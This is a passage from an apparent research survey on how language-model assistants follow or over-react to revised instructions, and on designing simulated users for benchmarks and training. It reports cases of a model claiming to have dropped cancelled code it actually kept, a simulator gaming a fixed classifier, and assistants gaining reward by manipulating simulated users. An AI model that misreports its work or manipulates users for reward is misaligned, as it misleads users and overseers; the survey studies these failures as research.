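| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
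| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed bonus) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed bonus) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

For the first five models, the size of the bonus varied with each input. A fixed bonus worked less well and had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-14B. All seven models kept at least 98% of the answers they had already got right. Redirecting attention in randomly chosen heads did not help.

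The repair works for direct questions about a current value, in dialogues whose phrasing the parser recognizes. The parser could have answered these questions alone, so the method is more useful as an experiment than as a product. It shows that attention can control the answer, but not that it caused the original error. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gained 47 points from the repair even though its attention had hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

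### Hiding the old instruction

Dokme and Heck tested the influence of old instructions by blocking attention from the rest of the conversation to the words in which the user had stated a value. In each of 214 pairs of dialogues, the same value appeared in the same place, and only a closing remark determined whether it was still current. Hiding a current value lowered the model's support for it, relative to the alternative, by 14.7 on a natural-log scale, compared with 6.3 for a replaced value. Some drop is inevitable when a value's only mention is hidden, but the difference suggests that models discount replaced instructions without ignoring them.

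They also looked at errors that arose in ordinary booking conversations with a simulated user. When the user had stated both an old and a new value, Qwen-7B searched with the old one 29 times out of 753, and Llama-8B 121 times out of 884. Hiding the old statement corrected 17 of the 28 Qwen errors that they could compare across all conditions, and 47 of the 121 Llama errors. Hiding random or unrelated text corrected 7% to 11% of errors. Hiding the old statement introduced errors in about 1% or fewer of the searches that had been correct.

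This is the best evidence that replaced instructions cause errors in conditions close to normal use. But about 40% of Qwen's errors and 60% of Llama's remained. Some of these may occur because the old value also appears elsewhere, such as in the assistant's own replies.

### Withdrawn instructions

*Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) measures how models respond when the user withdraws an instruction without replacing it. In each of 67 programming tasks, the user asks for a function and several extra helper functions, which can be empty, and later cancels one of the helpers. Zhu calls continuing to follow the cancelled instruction "revocation inertia", which is the same thing as relapse. A program detects it by checking whether the cancelled helper is still in the code.

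Qwen3-8B's relapse rate was 1.1% when the user had asked for two helpers, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. The user cancelled only one helper each time, so the number of withdrawn instructions can't explain the rise. The number of similar instructions still in force did increase, and the model may have continued the pattern. The relapse rate was already 23.3% immediately after the cancellation and did not increase over the next eight turns.

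Some of the code suggests that the model had noticed the cancellation. In one case, it wrote the cancelled helper with a comment inside saying that it "was removed as per the latest instruction". In another, it described the helper as no longer needed, defined it anyway, and told the user that it had left the helper out. These cases are hard to explain as the model losing track of the cancellation. They also mean that a model's claim to have dropped something is poor evidence that it did.

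Zhu's system, ReBIND, records withdrawn instructions as "tombstones", as Varshney and Yadav do. Adding a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length had no effect. Rewriting the conversation as a single list of current instructions left no relapses in the 378 usable answers, but 6% of the answers were no longer readable as code. The tests cover only Python tasks with instructions in Chinese.

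### Copying earlier answers

There are no assistant replies in Zhu's scripts, in Guo and colleagues' test with reassigned variables, or in Chen and colleagues' single-message tests, where accepted and rejected changes both reduced accuracy. Models can therefore act on replaced instructions even when they have no earlier answer to copy.

A model's earlier answer can cause errors even after the user has changed the request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later writes "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. With its UMAP code still in the conversation, the model copies over a setting that doesn't belong in the t-SNE version, which causes a bug. When the researchers remove the earlier answer, the model writes correct code.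 Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. The training method RLSTA targets a related problem called "contextual inertia".

They also compared four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations with and without the assistant's past replies. Answers were often as good or better when a one-sentence summary replaced each reply, while removing the replies lowered quality modestly. These results are averages over all kinds of follow-up messages, so they don't show how often copying causes stale anchoring. Another limitation is that the past replies in the main comparison came from the recorded conversations, not from the model being tested.

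The assistant's earlier replies can also help. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark that compares conversations with and without these replies, traces some errors to them. But it also finds that good replies restate less prominent conditions, which helps the model keep following them. Deleting all earlier replies would therefore reduce copying but risk over-updating.

### Stronger models and longer histories

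Simple selection errors are much rarer in stronger models. In Chen and colleagues' single-message tests, an accepted change lowered Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 17.6 points but did not lower GPT-5.6 Luna's. Zhu found no relapse in about 600 answers from each of two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code. In a test by Guo and colleagues with 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at more length, got all 36 right.

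Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models a task closer to real requests. The models had to book venues, catering and transport, or schedule sessions, after a long series of changed and withdrawn requirements. Each model gave the best possible answer in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the other answers were unreadable, incomplete or missing. None of the readable answers followed an outdated requirement.

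Successors to these models, and competing models, still fail when the current state is hard to work out. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move 16 parcels or software files between 16 slots, then asked models which item was in a given slot at the end. Some operations don't count because they were cancelled or took place in a test area. GPT-5.6 Sol, using a high reasoning setting and no tools, answered 9 of 40 questions correctly from the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, with nine answers cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

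These failures differ from stale anchoring, although Guo and colleagues present them as failures to use updated information. Each move depends on the moves before it, so the model must do a long calculation in which one slip makes the answer wrong. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 traced an item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next. Most of its wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but almost any wrong answer would, because 16 items changed places hundreds of times. On four trial logs, GPT-5.6 Sol went from no correct answers to four when the researchers inserted an accurate summary of the slots before the last 512 operations.

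## When does a model change too much after a partial revision?

Over-updating, in which a model changes more than the user asked it to, takes two forms. In the first, the user makes a real revision, but the model also drops or alters instructions the revision left in force. In the second, the user revises nothing, but the model mistakes something else for a revision. This might be an old preference mentioned in passing ("I loved Porto last year"), a question ("is Porto cheaper?"), a proposal the user then rejects, or text returned by a tool, such as a hotel page advertising a sister hotel in Porto.

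Researchers measure over-updating less often than stale anchoring. Many benchmarks record only whether the final answer was right, so a wrong answer could come from either error. Varshney and Yadav are an exception, since they score persistence and relapse on the same dialogues. In Tack and colleagues' benchmark, models may have lost some accuracy after task switches because they dropped details, but the scores don't show whether this happened. Most of the other evidence comes from neighbouring tasks, such as reasoning about facts, writing code and editing documents. All of it comes from tests of finished models, except for one training experiment with scripted conversations.

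### How far a change reaches

When a user who asked for a hotel near the station and under a price limit says "Make it Porto," the assistant should change the city and the station but keep the price limit. The message mentions only the city, so the assistant has to infer that the station depends on the city and the budget doesn't.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) divides a document's sentences in the same way. It contains 122 edits to synthetic research papers, each changing one fact. If an edit reduces a dataset from 215 documents to 80, the model must change every sentence that gives the number and any sentence that describes the dataset as "spanning a few hundred items", but leave unrelated sentences the same.

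The five models Kruthof tested corrected nearly all the sentences that stated the old value directly. When sentences only implied the old value, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, corrected 70.5% of them and the weakest corrected 14.8%. In most of its failures, Opus left the sentence unchanged. An assistant could avoid over-updating by changing only what the user names, but it would then miss changes the revision implies, such as the need to look for hotels near a different station.

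### Acting or asking

When it is unclear how much of the task a revision applies to, the assistant can guess or ask. The better choice depends on how likely each reading is and how bad each mistake would be.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the assistant has also booked a flight to Lisbon. "Make it Porto" might be narrow, moving only the hotel because the traveller will continue by train, or broad, moving the flight too. Let the probability that it is broad be $p = 0.2$. Acting narrowly when the user meant the broad change costs 10, acting broadly when they meant the narrow one costs 4, and asking costs 1 and always settles the matter. The expected costs are:

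$$\text{narrow: } 10p = 2 \qquad \text{broad: } 4(1-p) = 3.2 \qquad \text{ask: } 1$$

The assistant should ask. If asking cost 3, perhaps because the user is in a meeting, it should change only the hotel. The answer also shifts with the probability:

| Probability that the change is broad | Cost of acting narrowly | Cost of acting broadly | Best choice if asking costs 1 | Best choice if asking costs 3 |
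|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | Act narrowly | Act narrowly |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 | Ask | Act narrowly |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Ask | Act broadly |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.4 | Act broadly | Act broadly |

If the penalty for asking is 1, asking is best whenever $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.75. If the penalty is 3, asking is never best, because the better of the two guesses always has an expected penalty of about 2.86 or lower.

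Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, prove a general version of this rule, that an agent should acquire information when the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the penalty for acquiring it. In their example, looking up a missing record carries a penalty of 1/4 and avoids an expected loss of 3/8 in some situations but only 1/8 in others. Keeping the record available adds a small further penalty. The agent's total loss is 9/32 if it always looks up the record, which is worse than the 8/32 if it never keeps or consults it. The total falls to 7/32 if the agent looks up the record only when it matters enough.

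A fixed rule such as "the latest message wins" ignores how likely each interpretation is and how serious a mistake would be. Taken literally, it also discards the budget from an earlier message. A milder version keeps the latest value of each detail. That handles "make it Porto", but it leaves the flight unchanged because the message doesn't mention it. It also fails when a user writes "What about Porto?" and then "No, leave it", because it picks Porto, the last city named.

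### Rejected proposals and harmless questions

The most direct evidence on the second form of over-updating comes from Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark showed larger losses after rejected proposals than after accepted ones. They pooled results from ten models and examined the tasks that a model had solved in the uninterrupted conversation but failed after a proposal. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of the failed answers after a rejection, while the value that the user had just replaced appeared in 31.0% of those after an acceptance. On these tasks, signs of over-updating therefore appeared in a larger share of the new errors than signs of stale anchoring did. This doesn't prove that the rejected content caused the errors it appeared in, and some of the failures are probably ordinary variation between runs.

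Models can also do worse when the user only asks questions about a detail. In the coding tasks, that detail was the name of the function the model had to write. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% of these tasks both in the uninterrupted conversation and when the user changed the name, but only 58% when the user asked two questions about the name without changing it. Gemma-4-26B fell from 76% to 54%, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from 93% to 92%. The scores don't show whether the first two models mistook the questions for changes or failed in some other way, such as by not returning complete code.

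Chen and colleagues also trained four smaller models on scripted conversations. A frozen copy of each model read the current request as a single message. The copy being trained read the whole conversation and, as it wrote its answer, learned to match the frozen copy's word probabilities. This training used no reward and no live simulated user. Accepted changes, rejected changes, neutral questions and uninterrupted conversations had equal weight.

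On average, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 50.9% after accepted changes and from 31.5% to 38.6% after rejected ones. On maths problems, however, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.1% after accepted changes but fell from 37.9% to 23.3% after rejected ones. A model can therefore become better at applying accepted changes and worse at ignoring rejected ones, even when its training includes both. An evaluation that contained only accepted changes would have shown the improvement but not the decline.

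### Reacting to facts that change nothing

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models can tell relevant updates from irrelevant ones. Its conversations state general rules about made-up things, then add facts one at a time. Some facts support a conclusion, some defeat it and some have no bearing on it. After each fact, the model answers whether the conclusion holds. In one type of task, it also labels the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

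Here, "semantic override" means that a model labels a new, negative-sounding fact as weakening a conclusion that has already failed. This is only a labelling error, since the conclusion was false before and remains false. A second measure is closer to over-updating. It covers cases where the model has accepted a conclusion about one branch of a tree of categories, is given a negative fact about a neighbouring branch, and wrongly abandons the conclusion.

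The table gives both error rates and, as the opposite test, how often a model gives up a conclusion that a new fact defeats. All figures are percentages. The first and last columns come from the tasks with general rules, and the middle column comes from the family trees.

| Model | Semantic override (lower is better) | Abandons a conclusion because of a neighbouring branch (lower is better) | Gives up a defeated conclusion (higher is better) |
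|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.9 | 6.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.6 | 3.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 34.9 | 2.7 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4 | 4.1 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The high rates of semantic override mostly concern labels rather than answers. Only Llama-3.1-8B often changed its answer because of a neighbouring branch; the other configurations tested did so less than 10% of the time. The labels are also a fragile measure. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label before the answer instead of after it, the share of weakening facts that Gemma-4-31B recognised fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. Gemma-4-E4B had a semantic override rate of zero, but it labelled none of the truly weakening facts correctly.

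GPT-5.1 seldom over-updated and would rank near the top on a test of that alone, but it hardly updated at all when it should have. Gemma-4-31B did well on both, and letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering improved it on both, so a model can reduce one error without increasing the other. These tests concern beliefs about invented facts, though, and a model may treat a user's instructions differently. Neither Sadhu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues place the misleading text in a tool's output.

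### Constraints that disappear from code

People who build software with AI tools describe the first form of over-updating, in which they ask for one change and lose something else. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, analysed 13 public accounts of such projects. In four, something reverted after the user had corrected it. In five, requests about one part of the program repeatedly broke another part. In three, the tool changed material outside the request.

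One user had told the tool to store money as whole numbers of cents, but the tool dropped that constraint when it regenerated the code. Another asked for an email service, and the tool also added a second login library, which conflicted with the existing one and led to the first of three rebuilds. A third asked for file icons. The icons didn't appear, the file preview stopped working, and the repair that restored the preview removed the line numbers.

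These are people's own accounts, and Sato may have favoured troubled projects when adding cases, so the counts show what can happen and not how often. Some users blamed regeneration, meaning that the tool rewrites a whole file and loses a constraint along the way. Sato tested this explanation in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. Each trial had four steps:

1. Ask for a small shopping-cart program.
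2. Require it to store all money as whole numbers of cents.
3. Ask for an unrelated function that lists the three most expensive items.
4. Ask for the complete program and check whether the money rule survived.

Of 20 trials, Sato excluded two with faulty records and one in which the model broke the rule at step 2, although it corrected this at step 3. In two more, the model claimed to have kept the rule but didn't show the program. The model kept the rule in all of the remaining 15 trials, including seven in which it rewrote the whole program at step 3. Sato then ran ten trials with a broader request at step 3, to rename and reorganise the program. The model followed the rule at step 2 in eight of these, and kept it after the broader request in all eight.

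Rewriting a file in a short chat is therefore not enough to explain the losses. The samples are small, so the results are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 18.1% for the narrow request and 31.2% for the broad one. Sato does not present the experiment as a replication, because it differs from the users' projects. Their constraints could be tens or hundreds of turns old and their projects covered many files, whereas the test used one short file, stated the rule in its own message and displayed the whole program at the end. Most of the accounts also date from 2025, so newer models may be better at keeping constraints.

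### Restricting what the model may edit

One way to keep models from damaging things they had no reason to change is to limit what they can change. Lin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent whose notes may record a finished implementation in one project and a valid audit in another. When the audit becomes invalid, changing only its status produces a correct plan. Clearing both records also removes the outdated audit record, but the agent then repeats finished work in half of the possible cases.

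The test used six sets of notes, each covering four linked projects. The facts changed twice, and the model had to update the notes. In one version it could edit everything, and in the other it could edit only the items that an index linked to the change. The table shows the percentage of items that were wrong at the end, averaged over 18 runs. With self-review, the model could make a second pass after the second change.

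| What the model could edit | DeepSeek Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, one pass | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Everything, with self-review | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| Linked items only, one pass | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Linked items only, with self-review | 5.6 | 2.8 |

With self-review, the restriction reduced DeepSeek's errors by about 13 points, though the uncertainty range is 3 to 27. GLM made no errors when it could edit everything, so the restriction only made it worse. The index had missed 12 of 426 links. In one set of notes, this left two outdated items that the model wasn't initially allowed to correct. An incomplete index can reduce over-updating but leave some information out of date.

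Kruthof found a similar problem with plans. When Opus had to write a short plan before editing, the share of implied statements it corrected fell from 70.5% to 55.5%, possibly because the plan left out some of the sentences that needed to change.

Another remedy is to check each proposed edit before accepting it. Lin and colleagues replayed 130 of DeepSeek's proposals and found that 13 would have broken something correct. When they accepted a change only if it and everything it depended on passed a check, none did. This method improved the notes in 67 cases, compared with 48 when a single failed check blocked the entire proposal. GLM's 114 proposals broke nothing, and the same method raised its average error from 1.3% to 1.8% by blocking some correct changes. Whether checking helps therefore depends on how often the model over-updates. The checks also relied on exact rules, which ordinary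 requests rarely provide.

An agent can lose details even when it has room to keep them. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases from real projects, an agent rewrote its notes to help with a research plan and left out the status of another project's report. When the researchers added the missing paragraph back, the notes still fitted within the original size limit.

### Checking what should have stayed the same

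A test for over-updating needs a record of what the model should have left alone. Changes are fairly easy to check in document editing, because a program can compare the file before and after. *EditPPT* (2026) marks the shapes on a slide that a model must not alter. A slide passes only if the requested edit worked and nothing else changed without permission. Changes to other slides are counted separately as "over-editing". *WordInferBench* (2026) separately scores whether the model made the requested change to a Word document and whether it preserved everything else.

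*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) instead has the model make an edit and then reverse it, so the document should end as it began. This avoids labelling every part that should stay the same, and the benchmark applies it to 2,125 editing tasks in 52 fields. *Trip+* (2026) is closer to the hotel example. It tests whether agents can keep a travel plan workable and consistent with the user's accumulated wishes as needs and conditions change.

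Conversations are harder to check than files because an assistant can leave out the breakfast without deleting anything. Even with files, automated checks can report damage that isn't there. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) describes a check that rejected an exact, approved figure because the reference answer had been rounded.

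## How is a simulated user built, and how does it change its mind?

Simulated users differ most in what triggers a revision. The trigger can be a schedule written before the conversation, a rule that responds to the assistant, the output of a prompted language model, or patterns a model has learned from real messages. The trigger largely determines whether a program can check the revised request and whether the assistant can influence it.

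| Design | What decides the revision | Main cost | Can a program check the new request? | Can the assistant influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | A schedule fixed in advance | Preparing tasks with known answers | Yes | No |
| Rule-based | Rules that react to the conversation | Writing and repairing rules | Yes, if the rules pick from checked requests | Yes, within the rules |
| Role-playing | A prompted language model | Model fees for every message | Only if the prompt fixes the change | Yes |
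| Learned | A model trained on real messages | Data and training | Only if the designer specifies the change | Yes |

### Scripted users

The simulated user in Tack and colleagues' benchmark is scripted, with the turn and wording of every change fixed in advance. For example, a user booking a hotel would write "Wait, I need to correct that. The city is Porto" at turn three, even if the assistant had just found an ideal room in Lisbon.

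A scripted user takes little compute to run and gives every model the same revisions, with a known correct answer at the end. But its revisions don't depend on what the assistant says, so an assistant trained with it could not learn that reporting "nothing under 150 euros in Lisbon" makes the user more likely to change cities.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks with changing goals. In six of them the goal changes on a schedule, and in the other two the change depends on the assistant's results. AgentChangeBench moves to the next goal when the assistant has met the current one, while EHR-ChatQA revises the goal after a failure.

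### Rule-based users

Zhang, Chao and colleagues' own benchmark, Drift-Bench++, lets the conversation trigger a change in the user's request. Before any conversation starts, a program breaks each shopping or customer-service task into its conditions and links it to similar tasks the user could plausibly switch to. It runs every linked task and keeps only those with a valid answer. During the conversation, a second program determines whether the user switches to one of these tasks. A language model is used only to identify which condition a question is about and to word the reply.

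The assistant can trigger a change of goal in two ways. Each question or rejected proposal uses up some of the user's patience, and a change becomes possible when patience falls below a threshold. A question can also prompt the user to reconsider the thing it asks about. If the assistant asks "Does it have to be Lisbon?", the program may switch the goal to Porto. The user might then say "I'm not so sure about Lisbon any more" and name Porto only when the assistant asks where else they would go.

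Because users don't announce the new goal in full, agents have to ask about it. On retail tasks, an agent that never asked questions succeeded 33.3% of the time after the goal changed, compared with 61.9% for the best agent that asked. Zhang, Chao and colleagues used the benchmark only for testing.

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based simulated user in reinforcement learning. A program converts the assistant's message into a simple state, and a rule maps that state to a reply. For the hotel guest, a rule might be to answer "under 150 euros" when the assistant asks about price. The rules in *EAU* control what the user reveals but don't change its goal. A designer could add a rule that changes the goal, such as replying "make it Porto" once the assistant has shown two hotels in Lisbon. Such a rule would be as easy to check as a script, but the revision would still depend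 on what the assistant did.

Rules alone did not clearly improve training. On ColBench, where the agent questions a simulated colleague and then writes a Python function, agents solved 20.0% of tasks when trained with a language-model user, 17.7% with the rules, and 21.3% with an even mix of the two. These differences are small compared with the variation between evaluations. The full system reached 60.0%, but it also included a coding agent that could change the user's rules, the rewards and the training settings during the run.

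Cai and colleagues also recorded faults in the rules. One rule was meant to make the agent ask a minimum number of questions, but a counting error deadlocked 41% of conversations. When they let the simulated user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the simulated user gave away the reference solution. A filter meant to hide certain facts covered the wrong category. Such faults are easier to trace when the rules are explicit.

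### Role-playing simulators

A role-playing simulator is the easiest to build because it needs only a general language model and a prompt describing the user's goal and manner. The prompt can allow the user to change their mind and leave the timing to the model. For example, if the assistant tells a simulated hotel guest that Lisbon is nearly full, the guest might write: "That's a shame! Could we look at Porto instead? I'd still like three nights near the station, with breakfast, for under 150 euros."

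This message is a natural response to the assistant's news, but it is also unusually helpful. It repeats every condition, so the assistant can succeed by reading only the last message, and the conversation no longer tests persistence. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that prompted models repeated between 42% and 65% of the details in a request, compared with 39% for real users. They also compared the pacing of two prompted models with that of real users. The models revealed 70% to 77% of the request in their first message, while real users revealed 56%.

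Prompting a simulated user to revise its requests more often can have side effects. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, point out that a prompt asking for vaguer replies also alters the simulated user's knowledge, goals and behaviour. An instruction to change its mind could do the same. *MIMESIS* cites earlier work in which hand-written instructions made simulated users exaggerate the requested behaviour, by an amount that depended on the underlying model.

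Simulated users can also be expensive to run. Gul and colleagues estimated the price of 100 usable conversations, meaning ones that covered at least 80% of the request, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and were classified as human by at least one of three detectors. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the user, the price was $205.20, partly because only 6.7% of its conversations qualified. Without these criteria, 100 conversations would cost about $14.

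### Learned simulators

UserLM-8B learned from recorded chats with the usual roles reversed, so that the model predicted the user's next message instead of the assistant's. It sounded fairly natural but often left out parts of the request. Its successor, UserLM-2.0, adds reinforcement learning. Gul and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, trained it on multi-turn conversations from the WildChat collection, and then scored its own conversations as follows:

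$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the request's details that the user mentions. Termination rewards the user for ending the conversation only after mentioning all of these details. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier labels the messages as written by a real person.

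The researchers retrained this classifier every 25 steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned to exploit it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. With retraining, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for recorded human conversations. Generating a hundred usable conversations cost 11 cents, not counting training.

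UserLM-2.0 might write "actually porto, same dates" because real people write like that. But Gul and colleagues give it one fixed intent, and the reward doesn't directly check the order in which it mentions the details. If it was supposed to settle on Porto but asked for Porto first and Lisbon second, it could still get full coverage. The training also covers only chat, without tools or files.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models a different kind of change, in how committed the user seems. The simulator was trained on 8,040 real customer-service conversations in which the business hoped the user would leave contact details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each user turn for how committed the user seemed. During reinforcement learning, the simulator predicts a score for each of its own turns, and the reward compares the sequence of predicted scores with the sequence from the real conversation.

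The comparison allows for differences in pace. If a real user's scores were 2, 2, 4, 5 and the simulated user's were 2, 4, 5, the method would match the first simulated score to both 2s and find no difference except in length. This reinforcement learning raised the share of simulated users who left their details from 12.2% to 50.5%, close to the 51.2% of real users who did so. Annotators could not reliably tell the simulated conversations from real ones.

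The assistant can strongly influence this user. After hearing a high price, the hotel guest might write "That's more than I wanted to spend, I'll think about it." The guest now has less "intent", which here means willingness to go ahead, but still wants a room in Lisbon. The scores are also uncertain evidence of what users felt at the time, because Claude assigned them after reading the whole conversation.

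*MIMESIS*, from Meta, is the only one of these learned simulators with explicit training in revising requests. It goes through three stages:

1. The model learns to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples, which took about 4.8 days on 32 A100 processors.
2. It trains on 2,155 conversations whose real users explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. It learns to write a private thought before each public message.
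3. It practices 13 behaviours in customer-support scenarios, alongside other simulation tasks. The behaviours include adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, switching to another goal and contradicting an earlier statement. A third of the support scenarios call for no special behaviour.

In the third stage, the researchers assign the behaviour and the simulator decides how to express it. Given self-contradiction, the hotel guest might simply ask "So what's available in Porto?" as if Lisbon had never come up. A language-model judge then scores the conversation:

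$$r = \frac{2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c}{5.0}$$

Here $e$ measures whether the behaviour appeared, $p$ whether its timing made sense, $n$ how natural it was and $c$ how well the conversation fitted the facts of the task. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a simulator that ignored those facts entirely could still receive 0.9 by scoring 1 on the other three. The reward therefore favours believable revisions over ones that a program can check.

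### Consistency against revision

Most work on simulated users tries to stop them from changing unintentionally. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients who recover from depression after a few turns and students who suddenly write like postgraduates. The paper reports that its training method reduced inconsistency by over 55%. Consistency with the assigned persona rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% in mental-health conversations and 20.6% in tutoring.

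They tested three measures of consistency, including these two:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

$P$ is the simulator's prompt, $r_t$ is its message at turn $t$, and $J$ is a judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The first measure compares each message with the prompt. The second compares each message with all earlier ones, and a single conflict reduces that turn's score to 0.

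Suppose the prompt says that the guest wants Lisbon. The guest mentions Lisbon in the first two of five messages, then switches to Porto for the last three. A strict judge would give this sensible conversation 2/5 on the first measure and 1/4 on the second. A guest who never revised would score 1 on both. Training on either measure would discourage the guest from revising the request and from sticking to the revision.

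Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind. They used the first measure as the reward, so including the revision in the prompt may lead the judge to accept it. But if the prompt says only that the guest wants Lisbon and later Porto, the judge may also accept a guest who drifts back to Lisbon by mistake.

A better reward would compare each message with the goal $G_t$ in force at that turn:

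$$C_{\text{current}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(G_t, r_t)$$

The guest who switches to Porto and stays with it now scores 1, while one who returns to Lisbon in the last message scores 0.8. This scoring only works if the designer knows when the goal changed. Scripts and rules record the change automatically, but a simulator that revises freely does not.

### Intended changes and errors

The wording of a message can't show whether a simulated user changed its mind as planned. "So what's available in Porto?" might be a scheduled switch from Lisbon, or the simulator might have forgotten that it asked about Lisbon. Cai and colleagues list unplanned changes of intent among the faults of users simulated by language models, along with revealing information too early. Yet a real person could send the same message, and *MIMESIS* deliberately trains for this behavior.

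The safest approach is to decide what the simulated user will change before generating its message. For example, a program records that the destination city is now Porto, a language model writes the user's reply, and a check confirms that the reply matches the record. If the simulated user asks for Porto without a recorded change, the designer can treat it as an error and discard the conversation.

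Drift-Bench++ checks flawed opening requests with a method that could also serve this purpose. Two language models separately work out how a message differs from the true goal, and the message is kept only if they agree. A program then checks that the message includes the details it should and omits the ones it should hide. Finally, the program runs both versions of the task to confirm that the difference changes the answer as expected.

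A simulated user's private thoughts, such as those *MIMESIS* generates, are weaker evidence of a deliberate change than a record from outside the model. The thought "I'd prefer Porto now" suggests a deliberate change, but the same model writes both the thought and the message, so it could make the same mistake in both. Only an outside record can settle whether the change was deliberate.

### When the assistant can cause the revision

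Reactive users are more realistic than scripted ones, but an assistant can learn to exploit them. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier work in which a simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. The teaching model gained reward by changing the student instead of teaching better. A hotel assistant could learn to talk the guest out of breakfast whenever breakfast was hard to find.

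An assistant could also learn to avoid useful questions. Suppose there are eight rollouts of the hotel task. In four, the assistant asks whether the city matters and the guest switches to Porto, where suitable rooms are scarce, so only one succeeds. In the other four, the assistant doesn't ask, the guest stays with Lisbon, and three succeed. Under GRPO, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the average is −0.5 when the assistant asked and +0.5 when it didn't. Training would discourage the question, even though the assistant did worse after asking only because the guest's new request was harder.

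Drift-Bench++ limits this problem by giving each conversation a fixed number of opportunities for change. A question that triggers a change uses up one of these opportunities, so asking more questions doesn't create more. But a question can still affect which change occurs and how hard the new request is. Scripted revisions avoid both problems because the assistant can't influence them.

### Do harder users make better training?

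Bao and colleagues tested whether training an assistant with difficult simulated users helps it handle difficult real ones. Their simulated users were less forthcoming but did not change their minds. The simulated user wrote a normal reply, and a program replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]" before the assistant read it. The user's goal and knowledge stayed the same.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved after training with GRPO. The retail tasks come from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and ToolWOZ covers bookings for hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions.

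| Training user | Retail, full replies | Retail, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Masking hurt every model, but training with masked replies did not reliably help. In the table, it beat training with full replies by at most 2.5 points, while three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1. Mixing different amounts of masking or increasing it gradually made no clear difference either.

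A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made models ask questions five times as often after a masked turn, but success changed by less than two points. The models seemed unable to identify which missing detail mattered.

Bao and colleagues did better by changing how training assigns credit. In their method, STAGPO, the assistant writes a hidden note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The algorithm then compares turns from different rollouts when their notes describe the same situation. With 40% of user replies masked in both training and testing, the 4B model solved 81.5% of ToolWOZ tasks, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. But STAGPO reached 80.8% on the same test after training with full replies, so training with masked replies added only 0.7 points. It added 3.9 points for the 2B model.

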